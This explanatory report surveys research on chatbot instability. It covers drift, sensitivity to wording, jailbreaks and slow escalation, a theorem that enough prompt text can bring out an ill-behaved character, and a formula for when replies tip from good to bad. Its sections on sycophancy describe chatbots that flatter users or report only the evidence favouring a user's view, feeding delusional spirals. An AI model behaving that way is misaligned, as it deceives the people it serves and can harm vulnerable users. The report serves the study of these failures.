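# Why large language models are unstable and how users can steer them toward harmful outputs

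## How a chat model produces a reply, and what drift and instability mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their makers train them to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, but each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. A user can therefore move a chatbot from acceptable answers to harmful ones, even without meaning to.

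Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. The user objects that it is Sydney and keeps saying so over the next several messages. Whether the chatbot keeps answering Canberra depends partly on its training and partly on the messages already in the conversation.

### From context to next word

The model works from its *context*, which is all the text it takes in before producing the next word. In a chat product, the context starts with a *system prompt*, which contains instructions from the provider that the user usually does not see. Documents or stored notes about the user may follow. The *turns* come next, each being one message from the user or the model. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) represents the input for a reply as a sequence of the system prompt, the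 first user message, the first reply, and so on up to the user's latest message.

The program cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through dozens of layers. Each layer adjusts every vector using the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "capital" in the user's second message comes to reflect that the conversation is about Australia. An *activation* is a token's vector at a given layer. Researchers examine activations when they look inside a model.

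*Attention* is the part of each layer that mixes the vectors. It rests on the *dot product*: multiply two lists number by number, then add up the results. The dot product of (2, 1) and (1, 1) is 3, and that of (2, 1) and (1, −1) is 1. For the latest token the model computes one vector, the query, and for every token so far another, the key. A high dot product between query and key means a close match. In the account that Li and colleagues give, the weight on token j is

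exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where q is the query, kⱼ the key of token j, and d the number of entries in each. The formula turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Leaving out the scaling factor √d, scores of 3 and 1 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The model transforms the vectors of the tokens so far, multiplies each by its weight, and adds the total to the latest token's own vector. Many such calculations run side by side in every layer.

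After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final token's vector with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The same kind of formula turns these scores into probabilities. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. In practice, it stores earlier results to avoid recomputing them. A hundred-word reply takes more than a hundred rounds.

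Each round starts from the text so far, so the model's own words become input as soon as it writes them. Hidden markers show who wrote each turn, but the model processes both sides' words through the same attention mechanism. If the chatbot concedes at the third objection that many people do think of Sydney as the capital, that concession stays in the context and makes a fourth reply that builds on it more likely.

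The effect shows up in ordinary work. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems. The models received the instructions either whole or in pieces over several turns, with another model playing the user. Performance fell by 39% on average when the instructions came in pieces. The rewording involved in splitting them explains little of the loss, since models given the same pieces in a single message scored about 95% of the original level. The paper partly attributes the loss to models relying too heavily on their own earlier, incorrect attempts.

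### Base models, post-training and refusal

A *base model* is a model that only predicts text and hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. Given a question about Australia's capital, it may answer or it may continue with more quiz questions, since both are plausible continuations. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), this usually involves further training on curated conversations, rewards derived from human ratings, and training against a written specification of conduct. The resulting model is good at predicting what a particular character, the helpful assistant, would write. The paper's measurements inside models suggest that post-training ties a model to this character only loosely.

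A *refusal* is a reply that declines a request. Post-training makes refusals the probable continuation after certain kinds of requests. The model therefore produces a refusal the same way it produces the answer "Canberra", and the rest of the context can make a refusal more or less likely. Providers also add other *guardrails*, which are measures meant to stop harmful output while the model is in use, such as filters and account limits.

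Post-training also produces *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Earlier studies reviewed in *Not One Belief* (2026) found that sycophancy grows with model size and with training on human feedback, and traced it partly to raters who rewarded agreement.

Some of what looks like deference to the user may be an effect of the wrong answer appearing in the context. The experiments in *Not One Belief* separate the user's stance ("I think you are wrong") from the wrong answer itself, and for short factual answers the wrong answer accounts for almost all of the effect. By that finding, the word "Sydney" in the context matters far more than the user's displeasure. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that models update on any claim in the prompt, whoever makes it. In its experiments, the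 user and an outside source each back a different wrong option, and the setup also varies whether the user will see the answer.

A model can accept a false claim even when no user is making it. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), model-driven agents arranged a meeting over a shared message board while hostile agents kept posting that one participant was away all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked again. With the full conversation, 58% of answers were false. That fell to 2% when they removed the repeated claims that supported the error, but only to 50% when they removed only the most influential message, so the repetitions reinforced each other. This effect is relevant to the Canberra case, where the user makes the same point again and again.

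Models also partly give in to false statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models pushed back less on a false statement when it was part of a request for information than when the task was to check it, and that their corrections mixed affirmation with disagreement. If a user assumes Sydney is Australia's capital, a reply that praises their interest in Sydney and mentions Canberra in its third sentence is technically correct but easy to misread.

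### Four things that can change a reply

Suppose the chatbot does end up saying Sydney. The literature offers four explanations, and writers often run them together.

*Random variation* comes from the random draw of each token. If Canberra has probability 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, about one attempt in ten gives the wrong answer even when nothing else changes. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less probable tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. This removes the sampling randomness, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that small differences between runs remain because of how graphics chips handle decimal numbers.

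*Sensitivity to wording* means that the reply changes when the context changes in a way that should not matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that formatting alone could change the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, varied only the character that separates worked examples in a multiple-choice exam. Across 30 characters, the scores of three small open models moved by 18 to 29 points, and those of OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 33% to 79%, with an average of 69%. In a look-up task, a better separator also raised one model's attention to the relevant word by 25%, which links the effect to the weights described above. *Brittlebench* (2026) found commercial frontier models similarly susceptible to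 changes in the prompt such as typos and odd spacing.

*Drift* is a gradual change in a model's behaviour over a conversation while its weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same. One of its two forms, *instruction drift*, is movement away from a role or rule that a prompt assigns. Li and colleagues gave each of two copies of a chatbot a system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", had them talk for eight rounds, and tested at every round whether the rule still held. Compliance declined, and the chatbot under test began to follow its partner's instructions. In the same kind of conversation, the share of the model's attention on the system prompt also dropped from turn to turn. Li and colleagues hypothesise that this drop causes the drift, but their evidence shows only that the two declines coincide.

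*Persona drift* is movement away from the default assistant character, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) calls the "provider-specified personality". *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term for models drifting from an assigned role as a student with ADHD, which this report calls instruction drift. In its 1,200 conversations, reminders reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

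Drift is also not universal. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model broke its word limit as conflicting requests accumulated, then recovered after one reminder, while GPT-4.1 complied throughout. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models from 10 organisations through long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, and one barely drifted at all.

*Further training* is the only one of the four that changes the weights. If a developer retrains the chatbot on conversations in which the assistant stands by correct facts, its replies change for everybody. The user who argues for Sydney doesn't change the weights. A new conversation starts from the same weights, and the earlier argument doesn't affect it unless the product stores that argument and feeds it back in as context.

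Researchers who call models "unstable" usually mean sensitivity to wording or drift, and both persist with sampling switched off (temperature 0). *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) ran its main tests at temperature 0 and found that tiny changes to a request still altered whether the resulting code worked or was secure. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), also at temperature 0, adding 64 random characters with a note to ignore them changed the output about as much as moderate sampling would.

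*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) measures variation between repeat runs separately from variation between wordings. Three models picked genes from a fixed table, ten times for each version of the request, and repeat runs gave nearly identical lists. Between two similar wordings, however, the overlap in the chosen genes (1 for identical lists, 0 for nothing in common) was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. The wordings differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the variation may be a reasonable response to a different request. Consistent answers can also be wrong. On related tasks, Claude's lists were equally consistent but had no genes in common with the correct lists.

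The best evidence for long conversations again comes from Laban and colleagues, who define unreliability as the gap between a model's near-best and near-worst scores on the same instruction. When the whole task was in one message, temperature 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the task was spread over several turns, unreliability was still about 30 points even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. They explain that a difference of one token early on can cascade through everything after it. These figures measure variation in task scores, not drift in the model's character. But nothing in this mechanism suggests that temperature 0 would stop drift either, because every turn adds new input.

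### Three ways a conversation goes wrong

Lu and colleagues describe three ways that assistants left their usual character in their case studies. The first is a *jailbreak*, an input that someone writes to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. On their three open models, instructions to play a compliant character raised the *harmful-response rate*, the share of replies that a judge labels harmful, from 0.5–4.5% to 65–89%. The second is slow escalation, in which the user pushes a little further with each message. In the third, the user wants nothing improper, but the conversation goes astray because of its subject. They find this third pattern particularly concerning because it exposes people to unsafe replies they never sought.

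The Canberra conversation can follow any of these courses. A prankster might start by telling the chatbot to play someone who believes the capital is Sydney. A more patient prankster might first get it to agree that Sydney is the largest city, then that foreigners often take it for the capital, then that the official answer is a technicality. Or a user who misremembers the capital may mention Sydney several times while planning a school quiz and receive an answer sheet containing the mistake. The patient prankster and the honest quiz-setter could send very similar messages, and neither the model nor a researcher reading the transcript can always distinguish them. In each case, the change may be gradual or may occur as *tipping*, a switch from desirable to undesirable content. Researchers have proposed a formula for tipping.

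Lu and colleagues tested non-frontier open models with simulated users, so their cases show that these patterns exist but not how common they are in products people use.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical arguments | What must hold for any system that meets the stated assumptions | Whether a real product meets them |
| Measurements inside models | Which activations shift as behaviour changes and, when researchers alter them, whether they cause the change | What happens inside commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot access |
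| Controlled experiments | Cause and effect, because the researcher varies one thing at a time | How real people would have carried on the conversation, where a program or script plays the user |
| Audits of commercial chatbots | How a product on the market replied to researchers posing as users, with its guardrails in place | How many real users send such messages, or how the next version will reply |
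| Records of real conversations | What chatbots wrote to actual people who came to harm | How common such cases are, or what would have happened without the chatbot |
| Studies of spread between users | Routes by which one person's exchange can affect what others receive | How often behaviour travels those routes outside the test |

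## What probability theory implies about prompts and feedback loops

One body of mathematical work models only the chatbot and calculates how much text it takes to change the chatbot's behaviour. Another also models the user, whose beliefs shift with each reply and shape the next message. Both use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. In its simplest form, the new odds of a hypothesis equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, if the odds of rain are 1 to 1 and dark clouds are four times more likely before rain than before a dry spell, seeing dark clouds raises the odds of rain to 4 to 1.

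### A chatbot as a mixture of two characters

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one ill behaved. If P(s) is the probability that the model produces the text s, then

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

where P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ the well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has typed anything. The training data offers one way to picture this. Some of it came from courteous writers and some from abusive ones, and the model learned to continue both kinds of text.

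A prompt changes the weights. Text typical of the ill-behaved component makes it likelier that the rest of the conversation will follow that component too. By Bayes' rule, its weight after the text s is

w(s) = α P₋(s) / [α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)]

In the Canberra conversation, the ill-behaved component could be a character who agrees with whatever the user claims. Suppose this character starts with a weight of 1 in 10,000, and each sentence from the user is three times as likely in a conversation with it as in one with a truthful assistant. Each sentence then triples the odds, which start at 1 to 9,999. The character's weight is 2.4% after five sentences, 40% after eight, 66% after nine, and 98% after twelve. Every sentence carries the same amount of evidence, but someone reading the replies would notice almost nothing at first and then see a rapid change.

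### What the theorem requires

Wolf and colleagues turn this mechanism into a theorem. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of the sentence it would produce next. The theorem has three conditions:

- The model is a mixture of the two components, and α is greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved component's average score is at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt.
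- The components stay distinguishable. For text of any length drawn from the ill-behaved component, the logarithm of P₋/P₊ for the next sentence is, on average, above a fixed positive number β.

Under these conditions, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, however small. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

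In the Canberra example β is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, and twelve sentences are enough for ε = 0.1.

Because α is inside a logarithm, making the bad character rarer adds little protection. If training cut its starting weight a hundredfold, to 1 in a million, the user would need 13 sentences instead of nine to pass even odds. A related theorem covers systems that generate several replies and show the best-behaved one. Choosing among 100 replies adds about four sentences to the prompt needed in this example.

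The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but not that a user would find it. However, Wolf and colleagues also prove that, if the log ratios do not vary too widely, most sufficiently long texts drawn from the ill-behaved component have the same effect. A user who keeps writing in a similar way could therefore trigger the bad behavior without intending to.

The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, for any behaviour that a model has a finite probability of showing, but the theorem requires more than a finite probability. For example, a program could ignore its input and pick each sentence at random from a fixed list in which one sentence in 10,000 is harmful. It would have a non-zero probability of producing the harmful sentence, but no prompt could raise that probability. A model is vulnerable in the theorem's sense only if its bad behaviour belongs to a consistent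 character that earlier text can make more probable.

### How the chatbot's own replies change the odds

The nine-sentence calculation leaves out the chatbot's replies, which also enter the context. A truthful reply is more likely under the well-behaved component, so it shifts the odds back toward that component. If every user sentence triples the odds and every reply cuts them to a third, the user makes no progress. If each reply only halves them, the odds still rise, but the user needs 22 sentences to pass even odds.

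Wolf and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for conversations. The user can still succeed when the length of each message is limited, but the total text required grows with the total length of the replies. The proof also requires that the components remain distinguishable after any text that ends in a bad sentence, and that there is an upper limit on how far apart they are. The variance of the log ratio must grow no faster than the length of the text, and any bad sentence must be more likely under the ill-behaved component. A longer system prompt encouraging good behaviour likewise increases the amount of text the user needs.

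This protection lasts only while the replies stay good. If the chatbot concedes that many people think of Sydney as the capital, the concession counts as evidence for the agreeable character, just as the user's sentences do. In an exact mixture that draws its replies from its own probabilities, each of the many good replies lowers the bad character's weight a little and the rare bad reply raises it a lot, so the two effects cancel out on average.

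### Whether real chatbots meet the conditions

Anyone can split a probability distribution into two parts, so the mixture equation alone assumes very little. Requiring the ill-behaved part to stay bad after every prompt, even one that tells it to behave, is a much stronger assumption. Wolf and colleagues leave open whether real models divide in this way, but they report that the internal representations of positive and negative statements form separate clusters in Meta's Llama models. Lu and colleagues' finding that post-training ties a model only loosely to the assistant character is also consistent with this division. Neither result identifies a component with a fixed starting weight.

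The most direct test used Llama 2 13B chat. Since nobody can extract the model's true components, a separately trained model stood in for the ill-behaved component. The chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences of text typical of the unwanted behaviour, close to the length the fitted parameters predicted. A system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The model dates from 2023, and the tests covered attitudes such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so they don't show that a few sentences would get a current product to give dangerous instructions.

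Distinguishability is also uncertain, especially for the user's side of the conversation. If post-training included many examples of a stubborn user talking to an accurate assistant, the sentence "everyone knows it's Sydney" is almost as likely in a conversation with the truthful assistant as with the agreeable character. The ratio then falls from three towards one, and the sentence hardly changes the weights. The ratio could also shrink as the conversation goes on. If it were 3 for the first sentence, the square root of 3 for the second, the fourth root for the third, and so on, the odds would never rise more than ninefold, and the bad character's weight would stay below about 1 in 1,100 however long the user talked. Wolf and colleagues show that their result survives a slower decline, in which the gap between the components shrinks as a power of the prompt's length.

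Training may even make the components easier to tell apart. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times larger in the chat version of Llama 2 than in the base model. They conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier to bring out. In the Canberra example, if training cut the starting weight to 1 in a million but raised the ratio from three to nine, the user would need only seven sentences.

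Training might bring α, the weight of a whole character, to zero by removing the character and leaving only stray bad sentences, as in the program with the fixed list. The theorem would then no longer apply. Training cannot bring the probability of any particular sentence to zero, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every word a positive value. It is hard to verify whether training has removed a character, because Wolf and colleagues know of no natural way to extract the components from a real model.

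They suggest that a limit on prompt length could, in theory, serve as a guardrail. In the Canberra example, a cap of five sentences would hold the bad character to 2.4%, while a cap of eight would let it reach 40%. The cap would have to cover the whole conversation, since a user could otherwise spread the text over many short messages. A provider cannot use the theorem to calculate a safe limit, because it gives a prompt length that is sufficient to produce bad behavior, and shorter prompts may also work. It also doesn't cover filters and other measures outside the model.

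*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between the reward a model earns for good behaviour and its distance from the original model. Generating several replies and keeping the best one came close to this optimum on a safety dataset and a summarisation task. A model at the optimum could still be vulnerable to the prompts in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, because such prompts can exist however well the model behaves without them.

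### When the user's beliefs change too

Wolf and colleagues analyse an adversarial user, whose aim stays the same throughout. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model one who only wants to know the truth. *Delusional spiralling* is their term for a growing confidence in a false belief over a long conversation with a chatbot. Their simulated user reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

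1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it flatters the user by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
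4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of either answer. She starts undecided, and each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one answer or the other. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99% confident in the false answer within 100 rounds. This takes twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one. They ran 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

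With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they occurred in half of all conversations. For comparison, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random instead of flattering the user. It caused fewer spirals at every level above zero, because its errors did not depend on what the user had said.

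The simulation's settings explain why flattery is so powerful. A user who has come to favour the false answer voices it almost every time. An impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it in only 40% of rounds, so she tends to recover. Flattery raises that share to 40% plus 60% of π, which is more than half once π exceeds one sixth. Above that level, more conversation tends to take her further from the truth. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) also finds a critical threshold, using different equations. Above that threshold, sycophantic feedback amplifies the user's initial leaning, and her opinion can settle in either of two states, one of them delusional.

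Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first barred the chatbot from making anything up, so it could only choose which true evidence to report. Spirals became less common but still exceeded the impartial baseline when π was 0.1 or higher. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, the chance that at least one supports the false answer is 64%, so a flattering chatbot can support a mistaken user in that share of rounds, instead of 40%, without saying anything false.

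The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might flatter her. She did not know how often it did, so she estimated that frequency, π, along with the answer. This also reduced spirals, but their rate stayed above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate declined from π = 0.6 because flattery that frequent is easy to detect, and a user who detects it discounts the chatbot and stays roughly undecided.

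Even with both remedies, spirals exceeded the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more than the one that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

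Chandra and colleagues regard the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That holds only for people who learn from the chatbot, since someone who ignored it would never spiral. The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult. Starting with more confidence in the truth made spirals rarer but did not change the pattern. They take a rough range of 50–70% for realistic values of π from a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues (2025), which may be too high for harmful flattery. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that models in the same benchmark switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

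Batista and Griffiths also prove a related result for a chatbot that generates examples as if the user's stated hypothesis were true, when the user takes those examples for independent evidence. Across many users, the average belief does not change. For example, if a user is 70% confident in one of two hypotheses and the evidence is as strong as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, one reply either raises her confidence to 78% or lowers it to 61%. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, remains 70%. Individual users nevertheless become steadily more certain of the hypothesis they keep proposing, whether or not it is true.

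The researchers tested the idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then supplied further examples over three rounds. When these came from a random list that ignored the person's guess, 29.5% found the rule. With the unmodified chatbot, only 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. With examples chosen to contradict the guess, 14.1% found the rule, so independent evidence helped more than deliberate contradiction. The task typically took about five minutes and participants had no stake in the answer, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it leads to delusions.

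### Mutual amplification

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot flatters at a fixed rate, but a real chatbot also changes as its context fills with the user's ideas. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, combine the two effects in what they call bidirectional belief amplification. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it. The user, now more convinced, states it more strongly, and that statement enters the context and makes the next reply more extreme. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

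To illustrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both sides. The simulated users, with varying degrees of paranoia, worried that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The chatbot played one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Higher ratings for the user predicted higher ratings for the chatbot's next message, with a coefficient of 0.45. The coefficient in the reverse direction was 0.37, and both were statistically significant. Since a program played the user, the simulation shows how GPT-4o-mini responds to paranoid text but reveals little about people. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

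*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the psychiatric label. In the classical condition, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close to them who does not have it. A chatbot cannot have psychosis, and without systematic research nobody knows what most of the affected users are suffering from. This objection does not dispute the feedback loop. A harder problem is that a chatbot can have good reason to change its answer when the user supplies new information. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to distinguish such updating from sycophancy by comparing a model's shifts with those that Bayes' rule would justify. Further training based on this comparison reduced sycophancy.

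In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the feedback loop in the messages of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model of the order of delusional messages fitted significantly better when user and chatbot influenced each other than when the chatbot had no influence on the user. Users' effect on the chatbot was strong but faded within a turn or so, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines this kind of record in detail.

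The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, it roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message, while each of the other influences raised the odds by 50% or less. This fits the mixture argument, in which a bad reply makes further bad replies more likely. However, the order of messages cannot prove causation. Mehta and colleagues also studied only people who had already experienced severe delusional episodes, so their results cannot show how often such loops begin or how often a chatbot's correction stops one.

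## A proposed formula for when a reply turns from good to bad

The mixture theorem shows that enough text of the right kind can bring out bad behaviour, but it cannot be used to predict which sentence of a particular reply will turn bad. Neil Johnson, a physics professor at George Washington University, and his doctoral student Frank Yingjie Huo have proposed a formula that can. It uses a few dot products to calculate how many acceptable phrases a model will write before it switches to unacceptable ones.

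Their work began in April 2025 with *Capturing AI's Attention* (2025), which treats a single attention head as a physics problem. An attention head is one of the many attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. Later that month, Johnson and Huo (2025) derived the first version of the formula in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* and checked it against a simulated attention head, but not against a language model. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) later added an illustration from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019.

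In February, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) tested the formula on six small models, and the journal *Patterns* published it in October. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) appeared in *PNAS Nexus*. In May, the preprint *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added a larger model and several other tests. In July, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extended the derivation to many layers.

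### Three vectors

The formula uses three vectors:

- **C** represents the conversation so far. It is the average of the activations of all the tokens in it.
- **B** represents desirable content.
- **D** represents undesirable content.

To find B for the question "Is the Earth flat?", the researchers run six phrases such as "The Earth is round" through the model and average their activations at the second-to-last layer. They find D the same way, using six phrases such as "The Earth is flat." In the Canberra conversation, B would come from statements that the capital is Canberra and D from statements that it is Sydney. Whoever uses the formula decides what counts as undesirable. *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue*, a press text in Homeland Security News Wire, stresses that a "bad" answer can be accurate and still dangerous.

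Johnson and Huo compare C to a compass needle. If C's dot product with D is larger than its dot product with B, the next phrase will be undesirable. Subtracting the second dot product from the first gives one number, C·(D−B), where D−B is the entry-by-entry difference between the two vectors. A positive value favours undesirable content, and a negative value favours desirable content.

### Deriving the formula

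Suppose C favours desirable content and the model has already written n desirable phrases. The derivation treats these as n copies of B. The latest phrase is the query, so under the attention formula its weight on the earlier conversation is proportional to exp(B·C) and its weight on each desirable phrase is proportional to exp(B·B). This leaves out the scaling factor √d and the matrices that a real model uses to compute queries and keys. The attention-weighted context is then proportional to

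exp(B·C) C + n exp(B·B) B

The next phrase is undesirable if the dot product of this sum with D−B is positive:

exp(B·C) C·(D−B) + n exp(B·B) B·(D−B) > 0

Only the second term changes as the reply gets longer. Setting the left side to zero and solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = [C·(D−B)] / [B·(B−D)] × exp(B·(C−B))

The model writes n* desirable phrases, rounded up to a whole number, and then tips. There are three cases:

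- If C·(D−B) is positive, the reply is undesirable from its first phrase.
- If C·(D−B) is negative and B·(D−B) is positive, tipping is delayed. The conversation favours desirable content, but each desirable phrase moves the context a little towards D.
- If both are negative, each desirable phrase makes the next one more secure, and the reply never tips.

The delayed case is the surprising one because good phrases lead to a bad phrase. As the reply grows, the user's question receives a smaller share of the attention, and the model's own phrases increasingly determine what comes next. In Wolf and colleagues' mixture model, good replies have the opposite effect because they count as evidence for the well-behaved character. The two theories therefore predict different results when a model is made to write more good text before it continues.

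Delayed tipping also requires B·D to be larger than B·B, meaning that desirable content matches undesirable content better than it matches itself. This is possible only if D is a longer vector than B, because two vectors of equal length never have a larger dot product with each other than each has with itself. Johnson and Huo use unscaled vectors in their tests, so the differences in length remain. But GPT-2 rescales every vector to a standard length before each attention step, which the formula omits.

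### A worked example

The vectors in a real model have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show all three cases. In every row of the table below, B is (1, 0) and the exponential factor is 1, because B·C and B·B are both 1.

| C | D | C·(D−B) | B·(D−B) | n* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.9) | (1.2, 0.8) | −0.52 | 0.2 | 2.6 | Tips after three desirable phrases |
| (1, −0.3) | (1.2, 0.8) | −0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Tips after one desirable phrase |
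| (1, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Tips at once |
| (1, −0.9) | (0.8, 0.8) | −0.92 | −0.2 | None | Never tips |

In the first row, the balance starts at −0.52, and each desirable phrase adds 0.2. It reaches −0.32 after one phrase, −0.12 after two and +0.08 after three, so the fourth phrase is undesirable. A chatbot with these vectors would write three phrases about Canberra and then one about Sydney, and someone who read only the first three would have no reason for concern.

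The reply then stays on the undesirable side because the new undesirable phrase becomes the query. Its dot product is 2.08 with itself and 1.2 with each desirable phrase, so most of the attention that shifts goes to the undesirable phrase. Once the weights are scaled to sum to one, the balance jumps from 0.02 just before the undesirable phrase to 0.42 just after it.

A longer conversation has several parts, P₁, P₂ and so on, instead of a single C. Johnson and Huo give a version for this case that adds up their contributions:

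n* = Σᵢ [Pᵢ·(B−D)] exp(Pᵢ·B) / {[B·(D−B)] exp(B·B)}

If the conversation in the first row had an earlier message with the vector (0.5, 0.5), which leans towards D, n* would fall from 2.6 to 1.1 and the reply would tip after two phrases instead of three. An earlier message with the vector (−0.5, −0.5) would raise n* to 3.2, and the reply would tip after four phrases.

The order of the messages also matters, because the user's latest message is the query when the model chooses its first phrase. If the message (0.5, 0.5) comes last instead of first, the same attention calculation makes the reply tip at once. Johnson and Huo saw an order effect when they asked GPT-2 about vaccines, hurting others and self-harm. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that the answers were acceptable when the vaccine question came first, but when it came last, the answers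 that followed it were concerning. The model's answers also enter the context, so we cannot separate the effect of the questions' order from the effect of the replies in between in this example.

Johnson and Huo used the same reasoning to conclude in April 2025 that saying "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot has a negligible effect on tipping. They argued that polite words are probably at right angles to both B and D, so their dot products are close to zero and add almost nothing to the sum. They did not test this in a language model. A few months later, they gave an example in which extra content, such as politeness, lay in the same plane as the other vectors and produced two tipping points in a row. The effect of politeness therefore depends on where a given model places polite words, which the formula cannot determine.

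### From one attention head to many layers

To extend the formula to many layers, Huo and Johnson follow the prompt's share of the latest token's vector from one layer to the next. With C standing for the prompt, tipping occurs when this share falls to

B·(D−B) / [(C−B)·(B−D)]

For the first row of the table, this threshold is 0.28. In the single-head formula, the prompt's share after n desirable phrases is 1/(n+1), which falls to 0.28 at n = 2.6, as before. But a real layer adds the attention output to the latest token's vector. In the example, this adds another copy of B and halves the prompt's share, so the reply turns bad after one phrase instead of three.

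Adding more layers has the opposite effect, because each one brings back some of the prompt and delays tipping. The length of the delay depends on how widely the model spreads its attention. If the model concentrates on a few tokens, the first few layers determine the tipping point, and about five were enough in the researchers' simulations. If it spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens, every added layer delays tipping further, without limit. The exact number of phrases therefore depends on how the model is built, even when the single-head formula correctly predicts that it will tip.

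In 2025, Johnson and Huo expected large size to make the problem worse. They argued that successive layers bring good and bad content closer together, and that this amplification is far more likely in very large commercial models. Their argument is about how close the competing vectors become, while the later argument is about how long the prompt keeps its influence, so both could be right. Together they don't settle whether a larger model should tip sooner or later than a smaller one.

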